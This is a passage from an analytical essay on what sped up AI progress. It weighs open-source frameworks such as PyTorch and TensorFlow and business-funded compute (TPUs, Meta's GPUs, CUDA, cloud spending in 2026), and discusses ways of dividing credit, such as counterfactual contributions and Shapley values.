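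The hold-up theory predicts this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. By late 2022 most researchers used PyTorch, so a chip maker responding to the AI boom might have put its new effort there regardless of who owned the framework. Yue and Nagle reply that hardly any individuals switched from TensorFlow to PyTorch, but a company can also shift its effort by hiring new people or assigning different ones.

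A bigger difficulty is that chip makers' activity began rising in April 2022, five months before the public announcement. Firms that had heard about the plan in private talks could have acted early, but much of the early rise came from chip makers that were not on the first board. Yue and Nagle have no record of which firms Meta or the Linux Foundation had approached.

The newcomers' work only partly improved PyTorch for everyone. Some of it made PyTorch work on their own chips, which benefits their customers. When the study counts only PyTorch's main code, the estimated effect falls from 9.8 points to 6.3 and is significant only at the 10% level. Google counts as a chip maker here because nearly all its commits went to PyTorch/XLA, its add-on for TPUs.

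Nvidia was the exception. Its contributions fell even though it joined the board. Yue and Nagle suspect that Nvidia had little to fear from Meta, since PyTorch could hardly drop support for the most popular GPUs, and that shared governance reduced Nvidia's influence over the project.

The monthly chance that a Meta employee contributed to PyTorch rose from 12.1% before the transition to 15.8% during it, then fell to 12.4% afterward. Measured against only the year before the transition, Meta's later activity fell significantly relative to that of unaffiliated contributors. Meta chose the timing of the transition, so it may already have been planning to spend less on PyTorch.

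The two changes nearly cancelled out. Yue and Nagle describe the result once as a "very small increase" in participation and elsewhere as no net increase. Nagle's research group receives funding from the Linux Foundation, but this result does not flatter the foundation. It also does not support Meta's stated aim of accelerating AI research, at least in the first year. Wider hardware support, which came later, is a more plausible benefit. The PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Conference North America 2026* (2026) describes work on chips from Google, Amazon, IBM and AMD. But in *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, written on becoming head of the PyTorch Foundation, Collier (2026) warns that choice can narrow if performance work and documentation favour some vendors' chips.

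### What openness adds

Google would have had a good framework even if it had never released one. It had used a private system called DistBelief since 2011, including to train its cat-recognising network, and built TensorFlow to replace it. Facebook's researchers had Torch. Within these companies, openness added only outside help with a framework they would have had anyway.

Outsiders gave PyTorch substantial help, making about 41 commits for every 100 by Meta, although commits vary greatly in size. Meta could have hired more engineers to write that code, but replacing the nearly 21,000 unaffiliated people who filed issues would have been much harder, because each was trying PyTorch on a problem that Meta's own staff might never have met. Outside help also creates work. Maintainers told Osborne that they had rejected poor contributions and spent time and money training newcomers.

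Openness made more difference to everyone else than to the firms that released the frameworks. Without TensorFlow and PyTorch, more laboratories would have written their own frameworks, and engineers who changed employers would more often have had to learn a new one.

### What laboratories keep private

Leading laboratories share general-purpose software more readily than software they have tuned to their own models and hardware. Most tasks now have an open-source program and at least one private equivalent.

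| Task | Open software | Private counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Training across many chips | TorchTitan, DeepSpeed | OpenAI's training stack, much of Google's Pathways |
| Reinforcement learning | TitanRL, veRL | DeepSeek's training code for R1 |
| Running finished models | vLLM, SGLang | DeepSeek's DeepInfer |

Open-source software increasingly covers work that once required a large in-house team. TorchTitan, a PyTorch library for large training runs, combines five ways of dividing a model and its data among chips. In October 2026 the PyTorch Foundation described Zephon, an add-on that handles changes in the number of chips. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, a run saved on 16 GPUs resumed on 8, 32 or 64 with exactly the same batches of data. A laboratory that loses machines halfway through a run needs this consistency, because otherwise the model may see some texts twice and miss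 others.

Outsiders can rarely measure how much better the private software is. Simpson (2026), in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, gives one of the few direct comparisons. Running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Nvidia's chips, vLLM generated text at a rate within 6% of DeepInfer's. To get there, vLLM's developers made it 5.3 times as fast on a test of AI agents in the three weeks after the model's release. DeepSeek's engineers knew the model's design in advance, so their lead was probably large at first and small within weeks.

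The PyTorch Foundation, which published this comparison, also hosts vLLM. The result concerns running a finished model, which outsiders can use to test their own software. They can't check private training software this way, and its advantage could be much larger than 6% or close to nothing.

Laboratories have a reason to share routine improvements, because keeping them private creates ongoing work. A company with private changes to PyTorch has to fit them to each new release. Collier saw the result at OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, where teams kept private patches and put off upgrades, and their versions gradually diverged. If a company contributes a change to the public version instead, other people help to maintain it.

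### Better products or better models?

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of progress that openness might speed up. Integration progress means finding new uses for AI models, such as building one into a language-learning app. Safety progress means advancing research on how to make AI systems safe. Capability progress means making the most advanced models more powerful.

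Seger and colleagues argue that releasing a model helps developers build it into products more than it helps them make more capable models. Thousands of developers can adapt an open model to their own products, but few can train a better one. When they wrote, training a new model of this kind cost $10–100 million in computing alone, and good data and skilled researchers were also scarce. Outsiders may still have useful ideas, but Seger and colleagues expect the leading laboratories to be the ones that turn those ideas into more capable models.

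Their argument applies to most framework users, because a start-up that builds a product with PyTorch still lacks the chips to train a frontier model.

It applies less well to the laboratories at the frontier. OpenAI doesn't need a rival's open model to train a better one, but it does need a framework, and it already has the chips, data and researchers that Seger and colleagues consider the bottleneck. Frontier laboratories can therefore use an open framework directly in their training runs, which they usually can't do with an open model. Seger and colleagues also expect open models to enlarge the pool of AI talent over time. That point is stronger for frameworks, since students can learn PyTorch on a single GPU and use the same commands when they join a laboratory.

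Open frameworks have thus probably sped up capability progress more than the argument about models would suggest, but the gain to any one laboratory is limited. Suppose a well-funded laboratory would have needed two years to write a framework as good as PyTorch. Having PyTorch for free would put it at most two years ahead, and less if it could have used Theano or Torch in the meantime. After those two years, it could have progressed about as fast with its own framework as with PyTorch, except that it would have missed out on outside code and recruits already trained in PyTorch.

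## Which business lines paid for the infrastructure?

Advertising paid for most of Google's and Meta's accelerators, and video games paid for much of CUDA's early development. Microsoft and Amazon built their clouds for ordinary business computing before they rented machines to AI laboratories. These older businesses no longer cover the full cost of the infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than their operations brought in.

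A company can buy equipment for one purpose, use it for another, and pay for it with income from a different business line, so the table lists the original purpose, the actual use and the source of funding separately.

| Equipment | Original purpose | Later use in AI | First source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU | Running speech, translation and image models | Training Gemini, rental to laboratories | Advertising |
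| Meta's GPUs | Recommending videos and posts | Training Llama | Advertising |
| Nvidia's CUDA | General computing on graphics chips | Training most neural networks | Graphics chips, mainly for games |
| Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds | Renting servers to businesses | Training and running laboratories' models | Software and retail |

### Google's TPU

In 2013 Google realised that it would need twice as many data centres to use AI at any scale, according to *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). Its engineers based this projection on speech recognition, assuming that people would search by voice for three minutes a day.

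Designing a better chip was cheaper for Google than building a second set of data centres. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, puts the first TPU's speed and energy efficiency at 10 to 100 times those of the CPUs and GPUs of the time. Even at the low end, work that would have needed as many machines as Google already owned would fit on a tenth of that number. Jeff Dean ran Google's research division, but he describes an ordinary commercial motive.

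The first TPU could only run models that had already been trained. Google used it for speech recognition, translation and image classification, and later built TPUs that could also train models. Until 2023, Google's main AI workload was recommendation models for Search and advertising, according to Patel and colleagues. These models do little arithmetic for each byte they fetch from memory, so Google could accept lower peak speeds than Nvidia offered. Google changed the design once language models became the priority. The Trillium generation of TPUs has multiplication grids 256 units wide instead of 128, and twice its predecessor's peak speed on a similar area of silicon.

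Search gave Google a proven chip design, the software and engineers to go with it, and data centres that can last for decades. It also provided the money, since advertising brought in about 90% of Google's revenue in the mid-2010s. But Google didn't train Gemini on chips left over from Search. It expects its servers to last about six years, so it had probably retired most of its early TPUs before it trained Gemini 3 in 2025.

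### Meta's GPUs

Meta bought many of its GPUs to compete with TikTok. Its short-video service, Reels, had to recommend clips from accounts that users did not follow, which meant choosing from a far larger pool than before. Mark Zuckerberg recalled in a 2024 interview that Meta had run short of GPUs for this. In 2022 it decided to order enough for Reels and its other feeds, and then doubled the order in case of needs it could not yet foresee.

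Language models turned out to be that something. By Zuckerberg's account, about half of the order was for recommendations and half was spare capacity. He was describing a decision that had turned out well, so he may have remembered it as more deliberate than it was. But his account fits the dates, because Meta placed the order before ChatGPT showed how large the demand for language models would be.

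Meta's advertising created the need for the chips and paid for them. It still brings in nearly all of the company's revenue, accounting for $63.06 billion of $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

### Nvidia's CUDA

Nvidia funded CUDA with money from outside the market CUDA was meant to serve. It released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers would no longer have to write their calculations as graphics operations to run them on graphics chips. It was aiming at scientific and technical computing in general, and deep learning was then a small field. Researchers were already running neural networks on graphics chips before CUDA. Dean cites a 2004 result in which a GPU made one neural-network algorithm nearly 20 times as fast.

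Gamers paid for much of the infrastructure. Nvidia built CUDA support into its ordinary graphics cards, so everyone who bought one helped fund a feature that few of them used. Researchers could buy the same cards at consumer prices, and AlexNet was trained on two of them. A company that sold only scientific chips would have had to recover the same development cost from far fewer customers.

Gaming remained Nvidia's largest source of revenue for years after AlexNet. In the financial year that ended in January 2016, gaming brought in $2.8 billion of the company's $5.0 billion in revenue, while data centres brought in only $339 million, or 7%. Data-centre revenue first overtook gaming in mid-2020, 13 years after CUDA's release. For most of that time, revenue from AI customers could not have covered CUDA's cost.

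### Clouds and the laboratories that rent from them

Amazon began renting out servers in 2006 and Microsoft in 2010, mostly for websites and business software. Amazon started its own chip programme in 2013, when Google was worrying about AI, but according to Patel and colleagues, the programme was meant to make general-purpose computing more efficient.

Microsoft and Amazon bought accelerators specifically for AI rather than using spare web servers to train frontier models for their laboratory customers. Their older cloud businesses contributed sites, staff and cash. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and announced in 2020 that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, for which it also built a large cluster of its Trainium chips.

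Google has made a similar arrangement with Anthropic. In October 2025 the two companies confirmed a deal for up to a million TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate that the deal breaks down as follows:

| Part of the deal | Number of TPUs | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic buys the chips from Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner | 400,000 | $10 billion |
| Anthropic rents the chips from Google Cloud | 600,000 | $42 billion |

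That is about $25,000 for each chip bought and $70,000 for each one rented. The rent covers the building, electricity and upkeep over several years as well as Google's profit, so the two prices aren't directly comparable.

Google is also one of Anthropic's investors, with a stake capped at 15% and no voting rights. Such arrangements make it hard to tell who is paying for the infrastructure. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends $600 million of it renting the company's chips, the cloud division reports $600 million of AI revenue that came from its own parent. The division would report the same revenue if the laboratory paid the rent from subscriptions, but then the money would come from AI users.

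### Capital spending in late 2026

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the capital spending that the four largest spenders reported for July to September 2026. Microsoft's figure here is the total, just over $210 billion, minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Plan for all of 2026 |
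|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about +30% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI. Google comes closest to stating AI's share. It told investors that the "vast majority" of its spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI. Google spent about 65% of the infrastructure money on servers and network equipment and the other 35% on data centres.

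Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion, or 65%. Fitzgerald puts the share at over 73%, which doesn't match those two figures. The cloud division serves ordinary customers too, so 65% is closer to an upper limit on Amazon's AI share than an estimate.

Meta's figure leaves out some of the computing that Meta will use. The company owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion in total. Outside investors are putting up the other $33 billion or so, and Meta will repay them by renting the buildings once they are ready, from 2028 and 2029.

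### How far AI pays for itself

Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes enough detail for a rough answer. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash in the third quarter, against $51.4 billion of capital spending:

42.3 − 51.4 = −9.1

Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of new debt and $12.4 billion of new shares in the same three months. Together these sales raised more than four times the shortfall, so Alphabet was also raising money for later spending. Its plan for the year implies spending another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. In June it had announced that it was raising $84.8 billion from shareholders, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

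Alphabet's cash from operations would still have covered 82% of the quarter's capital spending. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Gerut, therefore exaggerated when he said that the company was now paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash".

Most of that cash probably came from advertising. Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, had an operating income of $39.2 billion. Google Cloud had $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Even if every dollar of Cloud's income came from AI, it would cover only 22% of capital spending:

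11.1 / 51.4 ≈ 0.22

This slightly understates Cloud's contribution because operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment bought earlier over its working life and uses no cash in the current quarter. Crediting all $8.4 billion of Alphabet's depreciation to Cloud raises the share to 38%, but this overstates it because Search uses servers too.

Depreciation also makes AI look more profitable while spending is growing this fast. If Google buys $30 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, it pays for them almost at once but charges only $1.25 billion a quarter against profit. Google Cloud can therefore report a record profit in the same quarter that Alphabet runs short of cash.

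Alphabet has also gained from the laboratories as an investor. Its stakes in companies including Anthropic and SpaceX rose in value by $99.0 billion in the second quarter and fell by $8.7 billion in the third, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026), a Chinese news report. These changes are mostly on paper, so Alphabet can't use the gains to buy chips unless it sells the stakes or borrows against them.

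Meta relies even more on its older business. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to −$2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta plans to move money to AI from its virtual-reality division and to create a new class of shares. Its new AI service, Muse, is expensive to run, but Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse could then turn a profit once its revenue has grown.

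Meta's AI revenue looks small if one counts only products such as Muse, but AI may also have raised its advertising revenue. Meta showed 10% more adverts in the third quarter than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, which explains nearly all of the 26% rise in advertising revenue (1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25). Better recommendation models could have contributed to both increases by keeping people watching for longer and matching adverts to them more closely, but so could economic growth or a change in how many adverts appear in a feed. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise to count as AI revenue.

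Amazon's free cash flow was negative too, so Microsoft was the only one of the four with a surplus for the quarter. Over the previous twelve months the four companies together had $62.4 billion left after capital spending, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. They have also committed to spending far more, and Alphabet's commitments alone come to $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. If AI revenue grows more slowly than the companies expect, advertising and cloud customers, shareholders and lenders will have to cover the shortfall.

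### Laboratories without an older business

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier by raising money from investors and renting most of their machines, without an advertising, retail or chip business to fund them. In November 2025 Patel and colleagues called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 the two best models in the world. Anthropic was less than five years old at the time, while Google was one of the most profitable companies in history.

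A large income doesn't guarantee a leading model either. Amazon spends more on infrastructure than Google, but neither of those two models was Amazon's. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Meta had more than enough advertising revenue to train a model of that scale. Yet in Meta (2026), Zuckerberg calls Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, "our first frontier model". Meta uses the label loosely, having called one of its Llama models "frontier-level" in 2024, but the more recent description implies that Llama had not kept up.

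These cases suggest that no single business line was necessary. OpenAI did not need an advertising company behind it, because it trained its early large models on machines from Microsoft, which makes most of its money from software and cloud services. Google trained Gemini entirely on TPUs, so it did not need Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek got its money from a Chinese hedge fund.

Gaming seems to have mattered more in the early years. Google could use TPUs for Gemini because researchers had already shown that deep learning worked, largely by using Nvidia's gaming cards. In 2012 the main alternative was a huge CPU cluster like the one Google used to recognise cats, and few university groups could have afforded one. Without gamers, researchers might have waited some years for an affordable chip.

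Older businesses mattered even to OpenAI and Anthropic, because someone has to buy the machines that a laboratory rents. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for a cluster and earns $2.5 billion a year from renting it out, after running costs. The company would take four years to recover its money, and until then it would need other income or lenders who trust it. A new laboratory with large losses would have had trouble borrowing $10 billion on its own.

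Google's rent guarantees show how much lenders value income from an established business. A data-centre lease typically lasts more than 15 years, but a cluster of accelerators earns money for only four or five. The building's owner therefore risks having a tenant whose chips are worthless and who still owes ten years of rent. For a site that will house Anthropic's TPUs, Google promised to cover the rent if Fluidstack, the small company leasing it, could not pay. Patel and colleagues report that such guarantees then became the standard way to finance these projects. Google's advertising income makes the promise credible, though the building is not counted in Google's capital spending.

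The cloud companies' older businesses may also have made computing cheaper for laboratories that don't rent from them. Google first developed its TPUs for voice search, and they are now cheaper to rent than comparable Nvidia chips, which puts pressure on Nvidia. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google's main rival, had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before using any TPUs, because Nvidia did not want to lose it as a customer. Nvidia prefers investing in laboratories to cutting its prices, so the estimate appears to treat its investment as a discount.

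Comparing firms can't show how much slower progress would have been without the income from these older businesses. There are only a handful of frontier laboratories, and the comparison would leave out any start-up that failed because nobody would build machines for it. Outside investors might also have paid for more of the machines if the large companies had not. They are willing to do so in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic now have products to show them, whereas Microsoft first invested in OpenAI more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

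## How should credit for the speed-up be divided?

No single division of the credit is correct, because frameworks and computing infrastructure achieve more together than they would separately. The best measure depends on what someone wants to know. TensorFlow and PyTorch each had rivals that could have done much of the same work, so losing either one would probably have delayed progress only a little. Losing every company-funded framework at once would have delayed it much more.

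### Why the shares don't add up

Economists often describe output with a production function, a formula that in its most common form multiplies the inputs together. Suppose that a framework makes research 1.2 times as fast and a fleet makes it twice as fast, so that both make it 2.4 times as fast. Logarithms then give the framework a share of

ln 1.2 / ln 2.4 ≈ 0.21

The framework gets 21% of the credit and the fleet 79%. But this split assumes that the fleet would double the speed of research even without a framework.

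Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell object that production functions treat inputs as independent even when they rely on one another. They suggest using a Wardley map, a diagram with a goal at the top and the things it requires underneath. On their map, building a deep-learning model requires a framework, the framework requires a compiler, and the compiler ultimately requires chips. The map shows these dependencies but has no quantities, so it can't be used to calculate shares of the credit. It also doesn't show whether a model needs PyTorch specifically or could use another framework.

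The biologist Richard Lewontin explained in 1974 why credit for joint work can be hard to divide. His article *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, and wanted researchers to study the outcome of each combination of the two instead of giving each a share.

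The same kind of table works for a framework and a fleet. The numbers here are invented.

| What researchers have | How much sooner a capability arrives |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 months |
| Framework only | 2 months |
| Fleet only | 6 months |
| Both | 12 months |

An input's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it:

Framework: 12 − 6 = 6 months

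Fleet: 12 − 2 = 10 months

These add up to 16 months, although the capability arrived only 12 months sooner. Together, the two inputs save 4 months more than the 8 (2 + 6) they would save separately. Removing either input loses those 4 months, so the sum counts them twice. Each figure still correctly measures the delay from removing that input alone.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides credit for the speed-up among the inputs so that their shares add up to the total. Each input's share is the average of what it adds to the speed-up across every order in which the inputs could be introduced.

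| Order | Framework adds | Fleet adds |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, then fleet | 2 months | 10 months |
| Fleet, then framework | 6 months | 6 months |
| Average | 4 months | 8 months |

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that the Shapley value is usually a better measure of impact than the counterfactual contribution. It is the only method that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal credit, an input that never adds anything gets none, and the credits for two separate projects can be added together. Sempere's most persuasive example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both invented. Each man's counterfactual contribution is zero, because the other would have invented it anyway, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

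Someone could reject the four conditions and instead divide the 4 extra months in proportion to what each input achieves alone, which would bring the framework's total credit to 3 months and the fleet's to 9. The Shapley value also depends on how we group the inputs. If we count the fleet as two inputs, chips and data centres, each useless without the other, the framework's credit falls from 4 months to 3.3. Sempere reports a larger effect in a hypothetical vaccination campaign. A charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if we count the government as one participant, but for only about 45,000 if we count it as ten necessary agencies.

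Another problem is that the calculation requires an outcome for every combination of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations and ten have 1,024, most of which nobody has observed. For example, we don't know how fast AI would have advanced with the computing fleets of 2026 and the software of 2010.

Lewontin's objection would remain even with perfect data. The 4 months credited to the framework are not a separate piece of progress, just as the mortar's share is not a separate piece of the wall. The Shapley value is a convention for dividing a total, and it is most useful when people have to share a bill. Courts face a similar task when several parties have caused damage. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) cites work by Ferey and Dehez, who found that the Shapley value gave reasonable results when the damage from each party's act depended on what earlier parties had done.

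### What a rival framework changes

Suppose researchers could have used a rival framework, B, instead of the one in the example, A. Together, B and the fleet would have brought the capability forward by 11 months. Removing A would then delay the capability by only 12 − 11 = 1 month, instead of 6.

To calculate Shapley values, we also have to assume how much time B saves without the fleet. If B saves 2 months, as A does, and having both frameworks is no better than having A, the results are as follows.

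| Measure | Framework A | Framework B | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual contribution, no rival | 6 months | – | 10 months |
| Shapley value, no rival | 4 months | – | 8 months |
| Counterfactual contribution, with rival | 1 month | 0 months | 10 months |
| Shapley value, with rival | 2 months | 1.5 months | 8.5 months |

The fleet's Shapley value rises because it can now be used with either of two frameworks, while both frameworks still depend on the same fleet. Sempere finds the same pattern in hiring. If three equally good applicants want a job, the organisation gets 75% of the credit for the work and each applicant gets about 8%, including the two who aren't hired.

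B's 1.5 months are odd for the same reason, since nobody used it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this by separating actual causes from unused backups. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. They count only Suzy's throw as a cause. But they set its degree of responsibility at 1/2, using the formula

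degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. For Suzy's throw, N is 1, because whether the bottle broke would depend on her throw if Billy had not thrown. By the same reasoning, if the outcome is that the capability arrives at least 11 months sooner, framework A has a degree of 1/2 and B has 0. With four adequate rivals, A's degree would fall to 1/5.

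These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total. When a candidate wins 11–0, each of the eleven voters has a degree of 1/6, and the sum is almost 2. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that the formula is also limited because it uses the smallest set of changes and ignores how many such sets exist.

None of these measures shows the effect of removing both A and B. That would cause a delay of 12 − 6 = 6 months, although removing A alone causes a delay of 1 month and removing B alone causes none. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses a similar case in which two people shoot a man at once and either shot would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference by itself, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person did wrong. Parfit therefore considers the effects of what they did together as well as the effects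 of each act. If we treat frameworks the same way, we find that they mattered a great deal as a group even if no single one did.

### Were TensorFlow and PyTorch replaceable?

Researchers had plenty of alternatives. Chainer's *Comparison with Other Frameworks* (2017) lists 15 in active development that July, including those based on Theano, Torch, Caffe and MXNet. Chainer had the eager style that later made PyTorch popular. Preferred Networks (2019), the Japanese company that developed Chainer, dates its release to June 2015, five months before TensorFlow's.

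Good ideas also moved easily from one framework to another. When the Montreal institute MILA stopped developing Theano, its head, Yoshua Bengio, wrote that other frameworks had "adopted and perfected" most of Theano's innovations. The innovations he lists include running models on GPUs without special code and rewriting computation graphs to save time and memory (Bengio, 2017). Chainer (2019) described the major frameworks as converging on similar syntax and functions. If any one framework had never existed, researchers would probably have found most of its features elsewhere before long.

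However, a framework with similar features could have been a worse tool. Paszke and colleagues argue that earlier eager frameworks either ran more slowly, as Chainer did, or used a less expressive language, as Torch and DyNet did. They were presenting PyTorch as the solution, so they had reason to stress its rivals' faults.

Counting 15 frameworks also overstates the number of independent alternatives. According to *Theano's contribution* (Saito, 2017), Theano inspired many aspects of Chainer, which in turn influenced PyTorch. If PyTorch had not existed, researchers in 2017 would still have had Theano, Chainer and TensorFlow, but several later frameworks might have been delayed or worse without Theano. Early university work may therefore deserve more counterfactual credit than its few users in later years suggest.

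The strongest argument against replaceability is that competitive frameworks are expensive to maintain. Adams and Khomh, in *The Diversity Crisis of Software Engineering for AI*, studied 20 popular machine-learning frameworks and concluded that companies were the main force behind the leading ones. Smaller organisations struggled to keep up. Bengio wrote that maintaining Theano's old code and matching its competitors had got in the way of innovation. Preferred Networks moved its research to PyTorch in December 2019 because having its own framework no longer gave it an advantage over competitors and it wanted to join a larger community. PyTorch appeared in nearly 70% of that year's NeurIPS papers that cited a framework, according to PyTorch (2019).

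Theano and Chainer's developers stopped work on them partly because the corporate frameworks existed, so the end of these projects doesn't show that they could never have replaced those frameworks. Bengio cited the "stimulating competition" among industry-backed software as a reason MILA could do more good elsewhere. Without TensorFlow and PyTorch, both teams would have had a stronger reason to continue, and many of the people who improved PyTorch might have helped them instead.

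If Facebook (now Meta) had never released PyTorch, researchers could have used Google's TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK or MXNet, which Amazon supported. The likeliest replacement for one company's framework was therefore another company's. If no company had funded a framework, a smaller group would have had to develop one. That group would have struggled to match the hundreds of engineers Meta assigned to PyTorch, especially once training runs needed thousands of chips.

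A common standard lets researchers run another group's code without translating it. Fifteen equally good frameworks with equal numbers of users would not have provided this benefit. But TensorFlow was the obvious alternative to PyTorch, so PyTorch's own contribution is the difference between the two as standards, plus any time it saved the field in settling on one.

Huawei has shown that another large company can build a replacement for TensorFlow and PyTorch. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026), Z.ai trained its GLM-Image model entirely on Huawei's chips with MindSpore, Huawei's framework. But Huawei had years of experience with TensorFlow and PyTorch to learn from, so its success is weak evidence of how quickly someone could have replaced them in 2016.

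### Joint costs

Dividing a fleet among business lines raises a similar problem. Suppose a company could build a data centre for its advertising business for $6 billion, one for AI research for $7 billion, or a shared one for $10 billion. Adding AI research to a planned advertising centre would cost $4 billion, and adding advertising to a planned AI centre would cost $3 billion. Those additions total $7 billion, which leaves $3 billion of the shared centre's cost that isn't an added cost of either business.

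Economists call this a joint cost. The Shapley value assigns $4.5 billion to advertising and $5.5 billion to AI, but an accountant could defend a different division, and no measurement taken inside the building would prove that division wrong.

Credit for the chips is even less settled, because a company can buy them for one purpose and use them for another. In a hypothetical case, a company spends $3 billion on 100,000 chips. It orders 60,000 to recommend videos and sell adverts, 30,000 to rent to cloud customers and 10,000 to train AI models. Two years later, half of the chips train AI models, and the video and advertising business and the cloud business use a quarter each. Advertising revenue covered $2.4 billion of the cost, cloud revenue $450 million and AI subscriptions $150 million.

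| Share of the fleet by | Advertising | Cloud | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of purchase | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Current use | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Source of money | 80% | 15% | 5% |

All three rows are accurate, but advertising's share ranges from 25% to 80% across them. Meta is a real example, since it ordered many of its GPUs for Reels and later used them to train language models.

Knowing what a company bought its chips for helps explain why it had them before it knew it would need them for AI, but is less useful for predicting what the company will do next, because plans change.

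The current use of a company's chips is a better basis for short-term forecasts of AI capabilities than the company's original plan for them, because a chip that is ranking adverts isn't training a model. But current use can't explain where next year's chips will come from.

The source of money matters for that longer forecast and for predicting how a recession or a tax on advertising would affect AI. But dividing credit by source can mislead, because a company can replace one source with another. If advertising income falls by $1 billion and the company borrows $1 billion, it can still buy the same chips. Advertising may therefore have paid for 80% of the chips even though losing that income would have reduced their number by much less than 80%.

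### Forecasts, policy and responsibility

For forecasts and policy, the useful quantity is the counterfactual contribution, meaning how much later the capability would arrive without a given input, allowing for substitutes. In the example with two frameworks, a rule that blocked only A would delay the capability by 1 month, a rule that blocked both frameworks would delay it by 6, and a rule that removed the fleet would delay it by 10. Using A's Shapley value of 2 months to predict the effect of blocking only A would overstate the delay by a factor of two.

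Parfit shows how shares of credit can mislead people who are deciding what to do. In his example, a hundred trapped miners can be rescued if four people stand on a platform, and four people are already going. If you join them, your share of the rescue is 20 lives, but you could instead save ten other people on your own. Saving the ten is better, because the miners will survive either way. A funder faces the same choice between a popular framework that others will support anyway and a neglected tool that nobody else will pay for.

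In another of Parfit's cases, rescuing a hundred people takes four rescuers, and you are one of only four people who can help. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, and you could save 50 elsewhere. You should still join, because all hundred people will die without you. Each of the four can correctly count a hundred lives as depending on them, so counterfactual contributions can add up to more than the total and still be correct.

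Sempere replies that people who consider only their own counterfactual contributions can coordinate badly. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each expects the other to choose the joint project, each calculates that joining adds 15 units and going alone adds only 10, so both join and they produce 15 units instead of 20. Parfit accepts that such cases exist, and thinks people should also ask what a group they belong to could achieve. Companies or governments negotiating an agreement should therefore compare combinations of everyone's choices. Once the others' choices are fixed, each should go by its own counterfactual contribution.

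Moral responsibility also depends on what people knew and could control. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility someone should have expected, given what they knew or ought to have known. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but not to blame if nobody could have known of the danger. Similarly, gamers made a causal contribution to modern AI by helping to pay for CUDA, but hardly any of them could have foreseen that result.

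*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts more weight on control. It holds an agent responsible only if the agent could have acted in a way that might have prevented the outcome, and it uses the Shapley value to calculate how responsible the agent is. In one example, an agent with an 80% chance of stopping the outcome is more responsible than one with a 40% chance. On this view, Meta is more responsible for a model it trains itself than for one that someone else trains with PyTorch, because the other developer could have used a different framework.

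Some responsibility may be impossible to divide. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* cites the philosopher David Cooper's 1968 argument that a group can be responsible without each member having a share. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions leave out people's intentions, which a moral judgement would have to consider.

### Scale or business line?

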